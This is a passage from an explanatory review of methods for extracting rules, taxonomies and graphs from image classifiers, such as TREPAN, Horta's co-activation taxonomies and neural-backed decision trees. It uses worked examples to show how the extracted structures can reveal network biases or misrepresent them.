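# Extracting rules, taxonomies and graphs from image classifiers to find biases and wrong concepts

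## What can be extracted from an image classifier, and what can be wrong with it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which are neural networks that slide many small learned pattern detectors over the picture, layer after layer, and compute the class from the results. During training, a computer runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its numbers, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody specifies what makes something a dog, so the weights can also encode patterns that the network's makers would not have wanted. *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) cites the example of a network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some of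 the images, which describes the X-ray machine and is unrelated to the lungs.

Reliance of this kind is a bias, because the feature occurs with the class in the training data but either does not define the class or should not be used to identify it. Extraction means deriving something readable from a trained network, such as a list of rules, so that a person can check it for biases and errors. The hope is that a radiologist who would never find "portable" among millions of weights will spot it at once in a list of twenty rules. This depends on the list representing the network accurately, which it can fail to do in several ways.

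### How a convolutional network arrives at a class

A toy network classifies pictures of five by five pixels, each either 0 (white) or 1 (black), as "vertical line" or "horizontal line". It needs two pattern detectors, or filters, each a three by three grid of weights. Filter A has 2s in its middle column and −1s in the other two columns. Filter B is the same grid turned on its side.

To apply a filter, the computer lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. Suppose the picture has a black line down its middle column. Filter A gives 6 when its middle column is over the line and −3 when one of its side columns is. Filter B gives 0 everywhere, because each of its columns contains one 2 and two −1s. The network sets negative values to zero and keeps the largest value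 from each filter, called the filter's activation, which is 6 for A and 0 for B. The last step scores "vertical" as A minus B and "horizontal" as B minus A, then picks the higher score. Here "vertical" scores 6 and "horizontal" scores −6, so the network classifies the line as vertical.

This network is simple enough to read and write as a rule, "if A's activation is above 3 and B's is not, the line is vertical". The rule uses a threshold to turn each activation into true or false, which is called binarisation. Even here, this loses information. A stub two pixels long gives A an activation of 4 and a full line gives 6, but the rule treats them alike.

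Real networks are harder to interpret, partly because of their size. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, has about 50 million weights and carries out about ten billion operations on a single picture. The layers add another difficulty. Filters in the second layer work on the output of the first layer, not on pixels, so a weight of 0.3 there has no meaning until one knows what the first-layer filter responds to. By the fiftieth layer, tracing meanings back this way is hopeless. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) also describes the common view that networks represent an abstract concept as a pattern of activations across many neurons. A list of every weight and operation would be a complete explanation of the network, as Gilpin and colleagues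 point out, but it would be useless to a reader.

### Rules, taxonomies and graphs

Extraction from image classifiers has produced three main forms:

- A rule gives conditions for a class: if the "bed" filter is active and the "stove" filter is not, the room is a bedroom.
- A taxonomy is a tree of classes in which each is a kind of the one above it: a German shepherd is a dog, a dog is a mammal.
- A graph consists of points and the links between them, for instance parts of an animal and the positions in which the network finds them relative to one another.

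An axiom is a single general statement in an extracted structure, such as "every German shepherd is a dog". If the structure can itself classify pictures, it is called a surrogate, meaning a readable model that stands in for the network.

Decompositional extraction derives rules from the weights and activations of individual neurons, while pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Both approaches predate the networks that people now study.

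In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, developed a decompositional method based on their system KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). One test problem was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene, for which biologists already had some rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes three steps. KBANN first turns the existing rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion and large weights on the links from its conditions. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to fit labelled examples. Finally, an algorithm extracts rules from the trained network, assuming that every unit is almost fully on or off and has kept its original meaning.

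Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the last link with a unit that has seven inputs. Three of them, A, C and F, have weights near 6.1, the other four have weights near 1.1, and the unit switches on when the total exceeds 10.9. One strong input and all four weak ones total only 10.5, while two strong inputs alone total 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and it can be replaced by the rule "at least two of A, C and F", which is called an M-of-N rule. Using such rules, Towell and Shavlik turned a promoter network of 3,000 links into one short table. They admitted that the table was "murky", but its error rate on new examples was no worse than the network's.

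Towell and Shavlik warned in their 1993 article that extracted rules can leave out conditions that matter to the network and include cases that the network would reject, mostly because many small weights, each negligible alone, add up. They saw no way to exclude such errors without copying the network.

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm, a few years later in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It feeds inputs to the network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests) to reproduce those answers. An ordinary tree-learner has fewer training examples to work with as the tree gets deeper, but TREPAN can generate more inputs and have the network label them. It considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. At each step, it extends the tree at the point where the tree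 and the network disagree on the largest share of all inputs. The method requires no knowledge of the network's design, so it would work on other opaque classifiers too.

Distillation follows the same outline, training a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. When the student is a tree or a set of rules, distillation is a form of extraction. One such student is the soft decision tree, whose branches carry probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Decompositional methods were also extended to deeper networks. DeepRED, which Gilpin and colleagues discuss, extracts trees from networks with any number of layers. These trees closely match the network, but they can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

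KBANN and TREPAN worked with inputs that already had names, such as a base at a known position in the DNA, a patient's measurements or a politician's votes, whereas an image classifier's inputs are pixels. Odense and d'Avila Garcez revived M-of-N rules for convolutional networks and tried them on one trained with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For a single first-layer neuron, which takes in a patch of five by five pixels, they found a rule of the form "at least 5 of these 13 conditions" that differed from the neuron's behaviour in 0.025% of cases. A shorter rule, 3 of 4, differed in 0.043%, and a rule with one condition in 0.13%. These rules are accurate and short, but nobody can check a statement about four neighbouring pixels against what they know about coats. Someone first has to label the filters with concepts such as "sleeve" or "collar", and these labels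 may be wrong even when the rule is accurate.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Craven and Shavlik distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 images into two classes and gets 900 right. Rules extracted from it get 880 of the 1,000 right and agree with the network on 920. The network's accuracy is then 90%, the rules' accuracy is 88% and their fidelity is 92%. With only two classes, either the network or the rules must be right whenever they disagree, so both are right on 850 images and both are wrong on 70. Of the 80 images on which they disagree, the network is right on 50 and the rules are right on 30.

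If the network relies on a shortcut, like the word on the X-ray, for 30 of the 1,000 images, all 30 could be among the 80 disagreements. The rules would then contain no trace of the shortcut, and the 92% fidelity would not reveal it. Someone checking the rules for bias would miss the shortcut and might well conclude that the network is unbiased.

The measurements for TREPAN show the same gap between the quantities on real data.

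| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of tree learned directly from data (C4.5) | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the extracted trees classify better than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time, learned directly from the data. In the promoter task, however, the tree is right more often than it agrees with the network. By the arithmetic above, the two disagree on about 14 examples in 100, and on five or six of those the tree is right and the network is wrong. This helps a biologist who wants to find promoters, but it makes the tree less useful to an auditor looking for the network's mistakes, because the tree doesn't reproduce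 some of them.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be wrong about how the network classifies images. Suppose every boat in a set of test photographs is on water, and the network recognises boats by the water. A surrogate with the rule "if there is a hull, it is a boat" would agree with the network on every photograph, but the two would disagree on a photograph of a boat on a trailer. An extracted statement is faithful if it describes what the network computes, and not only what it outputs. Comparing outputs on a fixed set of pictures cannot establish faithfulness. That requires looking inside the network, or changing the pictures and checking whether the output changes as the statement implies.

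### Three sources of a wrong axiom

A wrong axiom is an extracted statement that contradicts the reference used to check it, such as a dictionary of word meanings or a doctor's knowledge. Suppose the rules extracted from an X-ray classifier include "if the image contains the word *portable*, then pneumonia", and a radiologist rejects that rule. The network may be biased, but there are other possible explanations.

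The network may indeed have learned it. The test is then to paint over the word and see whether the diagnosis changes.

An odd rule may also come from the extraction rather than the classifier. For example, a filter may respond to any bright mark near the edge of the image, but have been named for writing because the person or program that named it happened to look at images containing writing. Or a threshold may have turned a faint, unimportant activation into "true". Gilpin and colleagues point out that an explanation that seems unreasonable may reflect a failure of the system or of the method that generated the explanation. More worryingly, they add, an unfaithful method can give a reasonable description of a system that decides by unreasonable rules. Neither problem can be detected by judging how reasonable an explanation looks.

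The reference may also be wrong, as it clearly was in Towell and Shavlik's work on promoters. The biologists' original rules classified only half of the examples correctly, and after training the network no longer used a large part of those rules. EITHER, a system that revised the rules directly without a neural network, dropped the same ones. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the deletions reflected the data rather than a quirk of their extraction method. If they had scored the extracted rules by agreement with the original set, they would have counted an improvement as an error.

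A correct reference can still be the wrong standard for judging a network if it groups things by a different principle. Zoologists group bats with mammals by descent, but a network trained only on pictures might group them with birds because they have wings, which is defensible as a description of appearance. An extracted taxonomy that places plants under amphibians seems harder to defend, but even then one has to ask what the taxonomy was meant to represent before blaming the network.

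A bias in the network calls for new training or new data. If only the extraction introduced the fault, retraining the network achieves nothing and may do damage.

### Feeding the result back into training

Mileo's paper proposes to make such corrections routine, in a cycle of five phases. The first phase extracts knowledge from a trained network, as a graph combined with probabilistic rules. The second validates that knowledge against common sense and knowledge of the field. The third generates explanations for human experts, and the fourth translates their feedback into changes to the extracted knowledge. The fifth injects part of the result into an untrained network, so that the next round of learning starts with that knowledge. KBANN already had insertion, training and extraction. Mileo adds the experts, and wants to inject knowledge into the hidden layers as well as the last ones.

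This position paper proposes three hypotheses but reports no experiments. The first is that graphs and probabilistic rules together are the best language for reconciling a network with human knowledge. The second is that injecting knowledge into any layer can yield models that are simultaneously explainable, robust and accurate. The third is that experts who adjust the rules step by step will improve both the quality of the system and people's trust in it. Mileo concedes that trust is subjective and has no ground truth, that the field urgently needs a benchmark for this kind of interactive learning, and that poor data or knowledge could spoil the symbolic part.

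The order of the phases is a further difficulty, because Mileo wants to reconcile the extracted knowledge with outside knowledge before any explanation reaches the experts. If reconciling means correcting, the rule about the word "portable" could disappear at the second phase, and the radiologist would receive a sensible explanation of a network that still relies on the label. The cycle needs to record every contradiction, along with some finding about its origin. Otherwise it is liable to hide a fault in the network or inject a correction for one that was never there.

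### How much work there is, and how researchers evaluate it

*Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, gives the best recent count of studies that use rules, trees, logic or similar structures to explain or constrain deep learning. The review covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, selected from about 50,000 records, and is not limited to image classifiers. Of these studies, 79 extract knowledge from a trained network, 71 inject knowledge during training, and 123 describe hybrids with built-in symbolic reasoning. Extraction has levelled off, with 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025, while hybrid studies rose from 46 to 69.

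Extraction and hybrid methods can overlap. The review lists a 2024 image-classification method by Padalkar and colleagues under extraction in one place and as a hybrid in another. It also leaves out some work because it only includes papers from highly ranked journals and conferences. An earlier review that it cites, by Ciatto and colleagues, found 132 extraction methods.

Studies evaluate their explanations with different measures and methods, and few test them on people. For images in particular, Stan and colleagues report that surrogates tend either to grow too large to read or to cover only part of what the network does. They also warn that a surrogate for the whole network can hide how it behaves on small groups of cases, and they recommend measuring fidelity separately for each group. In the worked example, if the 30 shortcut images came from a hospital that supplied 40 of the 1,000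 images, and the rules disagreed with the network on all 30, fidelity for that hospital would be at most 25%, compared with 92% overall.

The shortage of human studies matters because seeing how a model works may not help people find its faults. Mileo expects that a fault like the X-ray label would be unlikely to go unnoticed in a truly explainable model. But Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

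## A class hierarchy that placed plants under amphibians

Mileo's cycle begins by extracting a graph from a trained network. Vitor Horta, a doctoral student of Mileo's at Dublin City University, worked out one way to do this and then used the graph to derive a taxonomy of the network's classes. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) defines the graph, and *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues) adds the taxonomy. Horta's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (2023), gives the fullest account of both.

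One of the extracted taxonomies, from VGG-16, listed plants as a kind of amphibian. VGG-16 is a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The extraction took six steps to get from the network's activations to the axiom that plants are amphibians, and any of them could have introduced the mistake.

### From activations to a graph

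Horta first runs test images through the network and records one number for each neuron on each image. A filter outputs a map of numbers, so Horta replaces the map with its average. This discards where in the picture the pattern occurred and how concentrated it was. For example, a map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as a map with four 2s. The output neurons, one per class, are recorded the same way, and they are the only neurons that come with a name.

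The next step is to compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons. This means ranking the images by each neuron's activation and measuring how far the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. For example, if four images give one neuron activations of 1, 2, 3 and 50, and give another neuron 10, 20, 30 and 31, the correlation is 1 because the images rank in the same order for both neurons.

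The resulting co-activation graph has a point for each neuron and a link between any two neurons whose correlation is above 0.3. For MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network trained on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, the graph has 4,012 points and 184,144 links. Horta chose 0.3 by trial, since a higher threshold would have cut some classes off from the rest of the graph. Horta and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects every later result. The threshold also excludes negative correlations, because many graph algorithms cannot handle negative links. This loses information, since a negative correlation can indicate that the absence of a feature matters to a class.

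A link means only that two neurons tend to be active on the same images. If most frogs in the test images sit on leaves, a filter for green texture will correlate with the "frog" output whether or not the network uses that filter to recognise frogs.

### From the graph to a tree of classes

An embedding algorithm then turns each point of the graph into a vector, a list of 128 or 256 numbers, so that points with similar connections get similar vectors. Horta tried two such algorithms. Node2Vec takes many random walks along the links and gives similar vectors to points that appear on the same walks. FastRP (Fast Random Projection) compresses the table of links directly. Horta then discarded the vectors of the hidden neurons, leaving only those of the output classes.

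A clustering algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with each class as its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats until one cluster contains everything. With 100 classes this takes 99 merges, so the finished tree has 199 clusters, counting the single classes. Nothing up to this point uses the meanings of the classes, so renaming "frog" and "daisy" to "class 31" and "class 985" would not change the tree.

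### Naming the clusters

The names come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns by kind, so that "German shepherd" is under "shepherd dog" and "shepherd dog" is under "dog". Horta simplifies the relevant part of WordNet to a tree and drops any noun with only one branch beneath it. Every remaining noun is a type that needs a cluster. For each cluster C and type t, the method computes

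F = 2N(C,t) / (N(C) + N(t))

where N(C) is the number of classes in the cluster, N(t) is the number of classes of that type in the whole dataset, and N(C,t) is the number that are in both. F reaches 1 only if the cluster contains all the classes of that type and nothing else.

Horta's example is a cluster of two dogs and two cats, which are the only animals in the dataset. F is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, for "dog" and the same for "cat". For "animal" it is 2 × 4 / (4 + 4), or 1, so the cluster is labeled "animal".

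That leaves the names "dog" and "cat" to place. Suppose the four classes are German shepherd, pug, Persian and Siamese. If the clustering first paired the two dogs and the two cats, both names fit perfectly. But if it paired the German shepherd with the Persian, perhaps because both have long fur, and the pug with the Siamese, "dog" and "cat" each score 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, on either pair.

The method has to use every name. It assigns each type to a different cluster so that the total of the F values is as large as possible, and Horta made sure that there were always more clusters than types. (The toy tree has seven of each, which is just enough.) The four breeds take their own single-class clusters, where they score 1, so "dog" goes to one mixed pair and "cat" to the other. The taxonomy now contains the axioms "every Persian is a dog" and "every pug is a cat". The network may well have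 grouped these animals by their fur, which is sensible, but the naming step turned that grouping into false statements about species.

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then measures how well the set of classes that activate a feature matches the set of classes under a WordNet noun. A feature that matches no noun gets a low score instead of a name that doesn't fit.

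### Scoring a taxonomy against WordNet

Horta calls the agreement between an extracted taxonomy and WordNet semantic adequacy. It is again measured by an F-score, which here combines the share of extracted links that WordNet contains with the share of WordNet's links that the extraction found. The direct version counts only links between a type and the one immediately above it, while the transitive version counts every pair in which one type is anywhere above the other. If the extraction puts "German shepherd" straight under "dog" and skips "shepherd dog", that link is wrong in the direct version but right in the transitive one.

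The toy taxonomy with the mixed pairs has six direct links. Four are right: dog to animal, cat to animal, German shepherd to dog, and Siamese to cat. The links from Persian to dog and from pug to cat are wrong, so the direct score is 4/6, or 0.67. The transitive version adds a link from each of the four breeds to "animal". All four are right, so the transitive score is 8/10, or 0.8.

Horta extracted taxonomies from VGG-16 and from ResNets of different depths, using ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During training, the hierarchy-aware ResNets in the table had extra branches that learned to sort each image into broad groups from WordNet. The untrained network is a VGG-16 with random weights. Each figure is the best result across all clustering settings.

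| Dataset | Network | Direct, FastRP | Direct, Node2Vec | Transitive, FastRP | Transitive, Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Untrained VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Untrained VGG-16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
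| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

These figures come from the thesis. The workshop paper by Horta and colleagues reports the same ones except for the untrained network on CIFAR-100, where it gives a transitive score of 0.13 with both embeddings, and 0.24 instead of 0.23 for one direct score. The discrepancy affects how much VGG-16 seems to have learned. With Node2Vec, its transitive score is six times that of the untrained network in the thesis, but less than twice in the paper.

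A more serious problem with the direct scores is that an untrained network already gets about half as many links right as the trained ones. Part of this head start probably comes from the naming step, which uses WordNet's lists of what belongs to each type. The toy tree scored 0.67 even though it mixed dogs and cats as thoroughly as possible. Random filters also respond differently to bright and dark pictures, so classes with similar colours may end up together without any training. One could measure the head start for a trained network by shuffling its classes among the ends of the tree, naming the clusters again and scoring the result.

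A high transitive score is harder to get by luck, because in a deep tree a misplaced type near the top gives every class beneath it a wrong ancestor. The large gap between trained and untrained networks on this score is therefore the better evidence that the taxonomies reflect something the networks learned.

Since the best of many settings might be a fluke, Horta also compared the scores across all the settings. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 did significantly better than VGG-16 on both versions of the score. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 did not do significantly better on either version. The hierarchy-aware networks beat the plain ResNets on the transitive score for both datasets. However, these tests compare different ways of clustering the same few networks, so they cannot show what would happen if someone retrained each design from a new random start.

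Horta takes the results as encouraging evidence that adding outside knowledge during training makes networks more interpretable. The argument is somewhat circular, because the extra branches learned groups from WordNet and the score measures agreement with WordNet.

### Seven wrong axioms against one

A single score for the whole tree does not show which parts are wrong, so Horta also drew the part under "amphibian" for two of the ImageNet networks. VGG-16's subtree contained seven wrong axioms, including the one that placed plants under amphibians, which Horta calls hard to justify. The hierarchy-aware ResNet-152's subtree contained one wrong axiom, and Horta concludes that this network captured the concept more appropriately.

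The reference is the easiest source of error to rule out here, since WordNet correctly separates plants from amphibians. The naming step is a much more likely source. Suppose a dataset has three amphibians (tree frog, bullfrog and newt) and two plants (daisy and orchid). The clustering groups the daisy with the tree frog, perhaps because both appear against green leaves, and then merges this pair with the bullfrog and the newt. The orchid ends up far away, next to a butterfly.

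The cluster of four contains all three amphibians and the daisy. Its F for "amphibian" is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86, so it gets that label. "Plant" also needs a cluster. Any cluster with both plants would include many other classes, so the best remaining options are the two mixed pairs, each with an F of 0.5. If "plant" is assigned to the pair with the daisy and the tree frog, the taxonomy classifies plants as a kind of amphibian and tree frogs as a kind of plant, even though the network only responded in a similar way to one flower and one frog.

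Whether this happened with VGG-16 depends on which classes were in its "plant" cluster and how well the name fitted. If F was close to 1, nearly all of the plants were together in the middle of the amphibians, and the odd grouping existed before the naming. If F was 0.5 or lower, the axiom reveals very little about plants in general. Even with a good fit, the correlations or the embedding in the earlier steps could have brought the classes together. Ruling that out would require testing the axiom on the network itself.

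The difference between seven and one is also hard to attribute to hierarchy-aware training, because the two networks differ in other ways. According to the appendix to Horta's thesis, the larger graphs include only some layers because of memory and computing limits. VGG-16's graph covers ten convolutional layers, starting with the first, where filters respond to edges and colours. The graph for the hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 covers eight, all near the end of the network, where activations are closer to the final classes. Its vectors also have 256 numbers instead of 128. The plain ResNet-152 would make a fairer comparison, since its graph covers the same layers with the same embedding settings, but Horta's comparison of amphibian trees does not include it.

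Horta added the branches to an already trained ResNet-152 and trained it for only one more pass through the images. The most specific of the broad groups it had to learn were 16 categories such as "artifact", "food" and "living thing". Plants and amphibians both belong to "living thing", so training on these groups did not teach the network to separate them.

### Whether the graph follows the network

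Horta tested the embedding by comparing it with the network's mistakes. If the vectors capture how the network represents the classes, the network should more often confuse classes with similar vectors. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between similarity and number of confusions was 0.24 to 0.48, depending on the network and the embedding. On ImageNet, it was only 0.12 to 0.16. Similarity between ImageNet vectors correlated much more strongly with closeness in WordNet, at 0.43 to 0.61.

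The vectors are supposed to represent the network, yet they match a dictionary better than they match the network's own errors. Ties in the error ranking may explain this. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 images, so even a network that misclassified every image would leave about nine pairs in ten with no confusions. A ranking with so many ties cannot correlate strongly with anything. The low figures therefore don't prove that the embedding misrepresents the network, but they leave little direct evidence that it represents the network well on ImageNet, where the amphibian axiom comes from.

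The co-activation graph itself has better support. Horta and colleagues looked for communities in the CIFAR-10 graph, meaning groups of points with more links among themselves than to the rest. They used the Louvain algorithm, which needs neither embedding nor WordNet. It found three groups of classes:

- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- airplane, ship, truck and automobile

Ten runs gave the same result, and a setting that favours larger groups merged the animals into one group. In the thesis, Horta repeated the test on an untrained MobileNetV2, and all three resulting groups mixed animals with vehicles. The split between animals and vehicles must therefore come from training. Finding the split required no naming, so forced names cannot explain it.

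Horta also intervened in two smaller networks, one for handwritten digits and one for the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. For each class, Horta switched on the neurons in one hidden layer that were most strongly linked to that class in the graph. With seven neurons switched on, the clothing network gave the expected class for all ten classes. The digit network gave the expected class 80% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the linked neurons can push the network towards the class.

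Another intervention used PageRank, a measure devised for web pages, which scores a point highly if other high-scoring points link to it. Horta and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. In all three networks they tried, accuracy fell sharply when they started with the highest PageRank and stayed stable for much longer when they started with the lowest. The number of links a neuron had was a less reliable guide. Deleting the neurons with the most links did the most harm on CIFAR-10, did the least harm on the clothing pictures, and made no clear difference on the digits.

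The thesis presents the PageRank test as a way to interpret bias, because important neurons might be where a network's biases lie. The test found important neurons but identified no specific bias. A neuron can be important because it detects wheels, as a vehicle classifier should. Finding a bias requires knowing what a neuron responds to and whether that should affect the classification, and the graph doesn't contain this information for hidden neurons. Horta leaves bias detection largely to future work and suggests that rules extracted from the network might help expose biases and wrong axioms. Others have since extended the method beyond images. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies PageRank and Louvain to networks that choose actions.

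### Hierarchies built from the network's mistakes

A simpler way to obtain a hierarchy is to look at which classes the network confuses. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) does this with a visual tool called Blocks. Its main display is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell gives the number of images with that combination of true and predicted class. When similar classes are next to each other, the mistakes form square blocks along the diagonal.

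For several ImageNet classifiers, more than 98% of mistakes fell within two blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Each contained smaller blocks. Ordering the classes by WordNet produced the same pattern, although none of the networks had used WordNet's hierarchy in training. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, began to separate the two large groups after a single pass through the training images and only later learned to tell similar classes apart. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) has since studied this order of learning by counting every prediction of a specific class, such as "bulldog", as a prediction of the broader classes above it too.

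Alsallakh and colleagues then built the hierarchy into AlexNet, and Horta's hierarchy-aware networks come from this work. The team added branches to the convolutional layers that had to sort images into broad groups, three at the first layer and more at later ones, and removed the branches after training. Training with the hierarchy made the network more accurate. The share of images whose correct class was not among its top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.02%.

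Blocks also helped reveal some actual biases, which Horta's taxonomies did not. In GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, the neuron most relevant to strawberries at one layer responded to red objects in general. Unripe strawberries and strawberries in grey images did not activate it, and the network often misclassified them. Alsallakh and colleagues then turned all 50,000 validation images grey and classified them again. Performance fell by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls and 42 for lipsticks, but hardly at all for electronic equipment or seats. The training pictures of lifeboats all shared a particular colour, and the network relied on it even though lifeboats have a distinctive shape. The amphibian axiom lacks this kind of evidence, in which researchers change the pictures and see the output change.

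Other mistakes came from ImageNet itself. Alsallakh and colleagues examined classes that were rarely similar but often confused. They found duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and pairs in which one class was a kind of the other, such as "coffee mug" and "cup". About 5% of the classes had problems like these. WordNet's hierarchy also had faults, such as placing fruit and edible fruit in separate branches. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls the WordNet hierarchy "noisy and inconsistent" for ImageNet, replaces it with three levels and keeps only 505 of the specific classes.

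Matching class labels to WordNet can also introduce errors. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) found that an automatic match for the CIFAR-100 labels included wrong meanings for 13 of the 100 classes, such as sealing wax for "seal" and a beam of light for "ray". Horta linked these labels by hand, which should have avoided most such errors.

Confusions come directly from the network's outputs, so a hierarchy built on them needs no correlations or embedding. But it has no information for relating classes that the network never confuses, and by itself it cannot show why the network confuses two classes. Horta and colleagues object that Blocks also depends on a person inspecting the display, whereas their own method runs automatically and can examine separate layers.

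### Trees that make the decision

In Horta's method and in Blocks, the tree describes the network but plays no part in classification. In *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), the tree does the classifying. A neural-backed decision tree replaces only the last layer of a network. That layer normally holds a list of weights for each class and scores the class by how well the image's features match the list. Wan and colleagues cluster these lists, again from the bottom up, and give each branching point the average of the lists beneath it. As an image passes down the tree, each branch gets a probability based on how well the image's features match that branch's list.

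The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, if the root gives 0.55 to the left branch and 0.45 to the right, two classes on the left that get 0.5 each both end up with 0.275. A class on the right that gets 0.95 ends up with 0.43, so the tree predicts it even though the root gave the left branch a higher probability. This lets the tree recover from an uncertain early decision, but a reader who follows the likelier branch at each step won't always reach the predicted class.

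The trees lost little or no accuracy. With WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, the tree scored 97.55% on CIFAR-10 and 82.97% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.62% and 82.09% for the original network. On ImageNet, a tree built on another network scored 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for that network.

These results depended on further training with the tree in place. Without it, the tree for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 scored 61.93%, while the original network scored 75.92%. A tree built from the weights of an ordinary network is therefore a poor account of how that network classifies images. After the extra training, the tree is faithful to the network's last stage because it has replaced that stage. The layers that produce the image's features are still as hard to interpret as before.

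Wan and colleagues also built the tree from WordNet's hierarchy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 74.08%, against 77.09% for the tree built from the weights. They attribute the gap to WordNet ignoring appearance, as zoologists do when they group bats. In WordNet a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but in photographs birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky. A cluster of birds and planes would count as an error under semantic adequacy, and we cannot tell from the score whether the cluster is a useful way to classify pictures or a bias towards the sky.

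WordNet's hierarchy sometimes works better than one built from a classifier's weights. *HCL-FF* (2026), which trains networks without the usual backward pass through the layers, got its best accuracy with WordNet's hierarchy, though the weight-based one came close.

Neural-backed decision trees use a far more cautious naming method than Horta's. Wan and colleagues give each cluster the most specific WordNet noun that covers everything in it. A cluster of a daisy and a tree frog would be named something like "organism", which is vague but true. A cluster could be named "plant" only if everything in it was a plant, so the axiom about amphibians could not arise. However, many of the names are too general to be informative. WordNet has no noun that groups a fish with a boat because both are found in water, or a pencil with a wire because they have a similar shape. The link to water would be especially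 useful to a reader looking for biases.

Wan and colleagues tested whether people could use the trees to catch mistakes. They showed participants three images and asked which one the network had misclassified. Participants who saw all of the tree's decisions except the final one picked the right image in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 for those who saw class probabilities and heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. The tree was the better aid, but random guessing would have been right about 200 times.

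In another test, the images were so blurred that people had to rely on the models. Each model was right on only 30% of the images. Participants agreed with the tree's answer 52% of the time and with the original network's answer 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in trust, but a readable path such as "animal, mammal, cat" also made people more willing to accept an answer that was usually wrong.

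## Rules over filters, reviewed by medical experts: ERIC and the work that followed

ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) starts from a trained network, as Horta's method does, but it produces rules that can classify pictures on their own. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) developed it at Fujitsu and tried it on photographs of roads. Researchers at Fujitsu and City, University of London then applied it to chest X-rays and had a doctor reject filters that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis. A rejected filter might reflect a bias, such as reliance on the word "portable", or it might only look odd to a doctor, and most of the studies did not test which was the case.

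### From activations to rules

ERIC runs the training images through the network and reduces each filter's map to one number by summing the absolute values in the map. In a network that sets negative activations to zero, this sum is Horta's average multiplied by a constant, so it also discards where in the image the pattern occurred.

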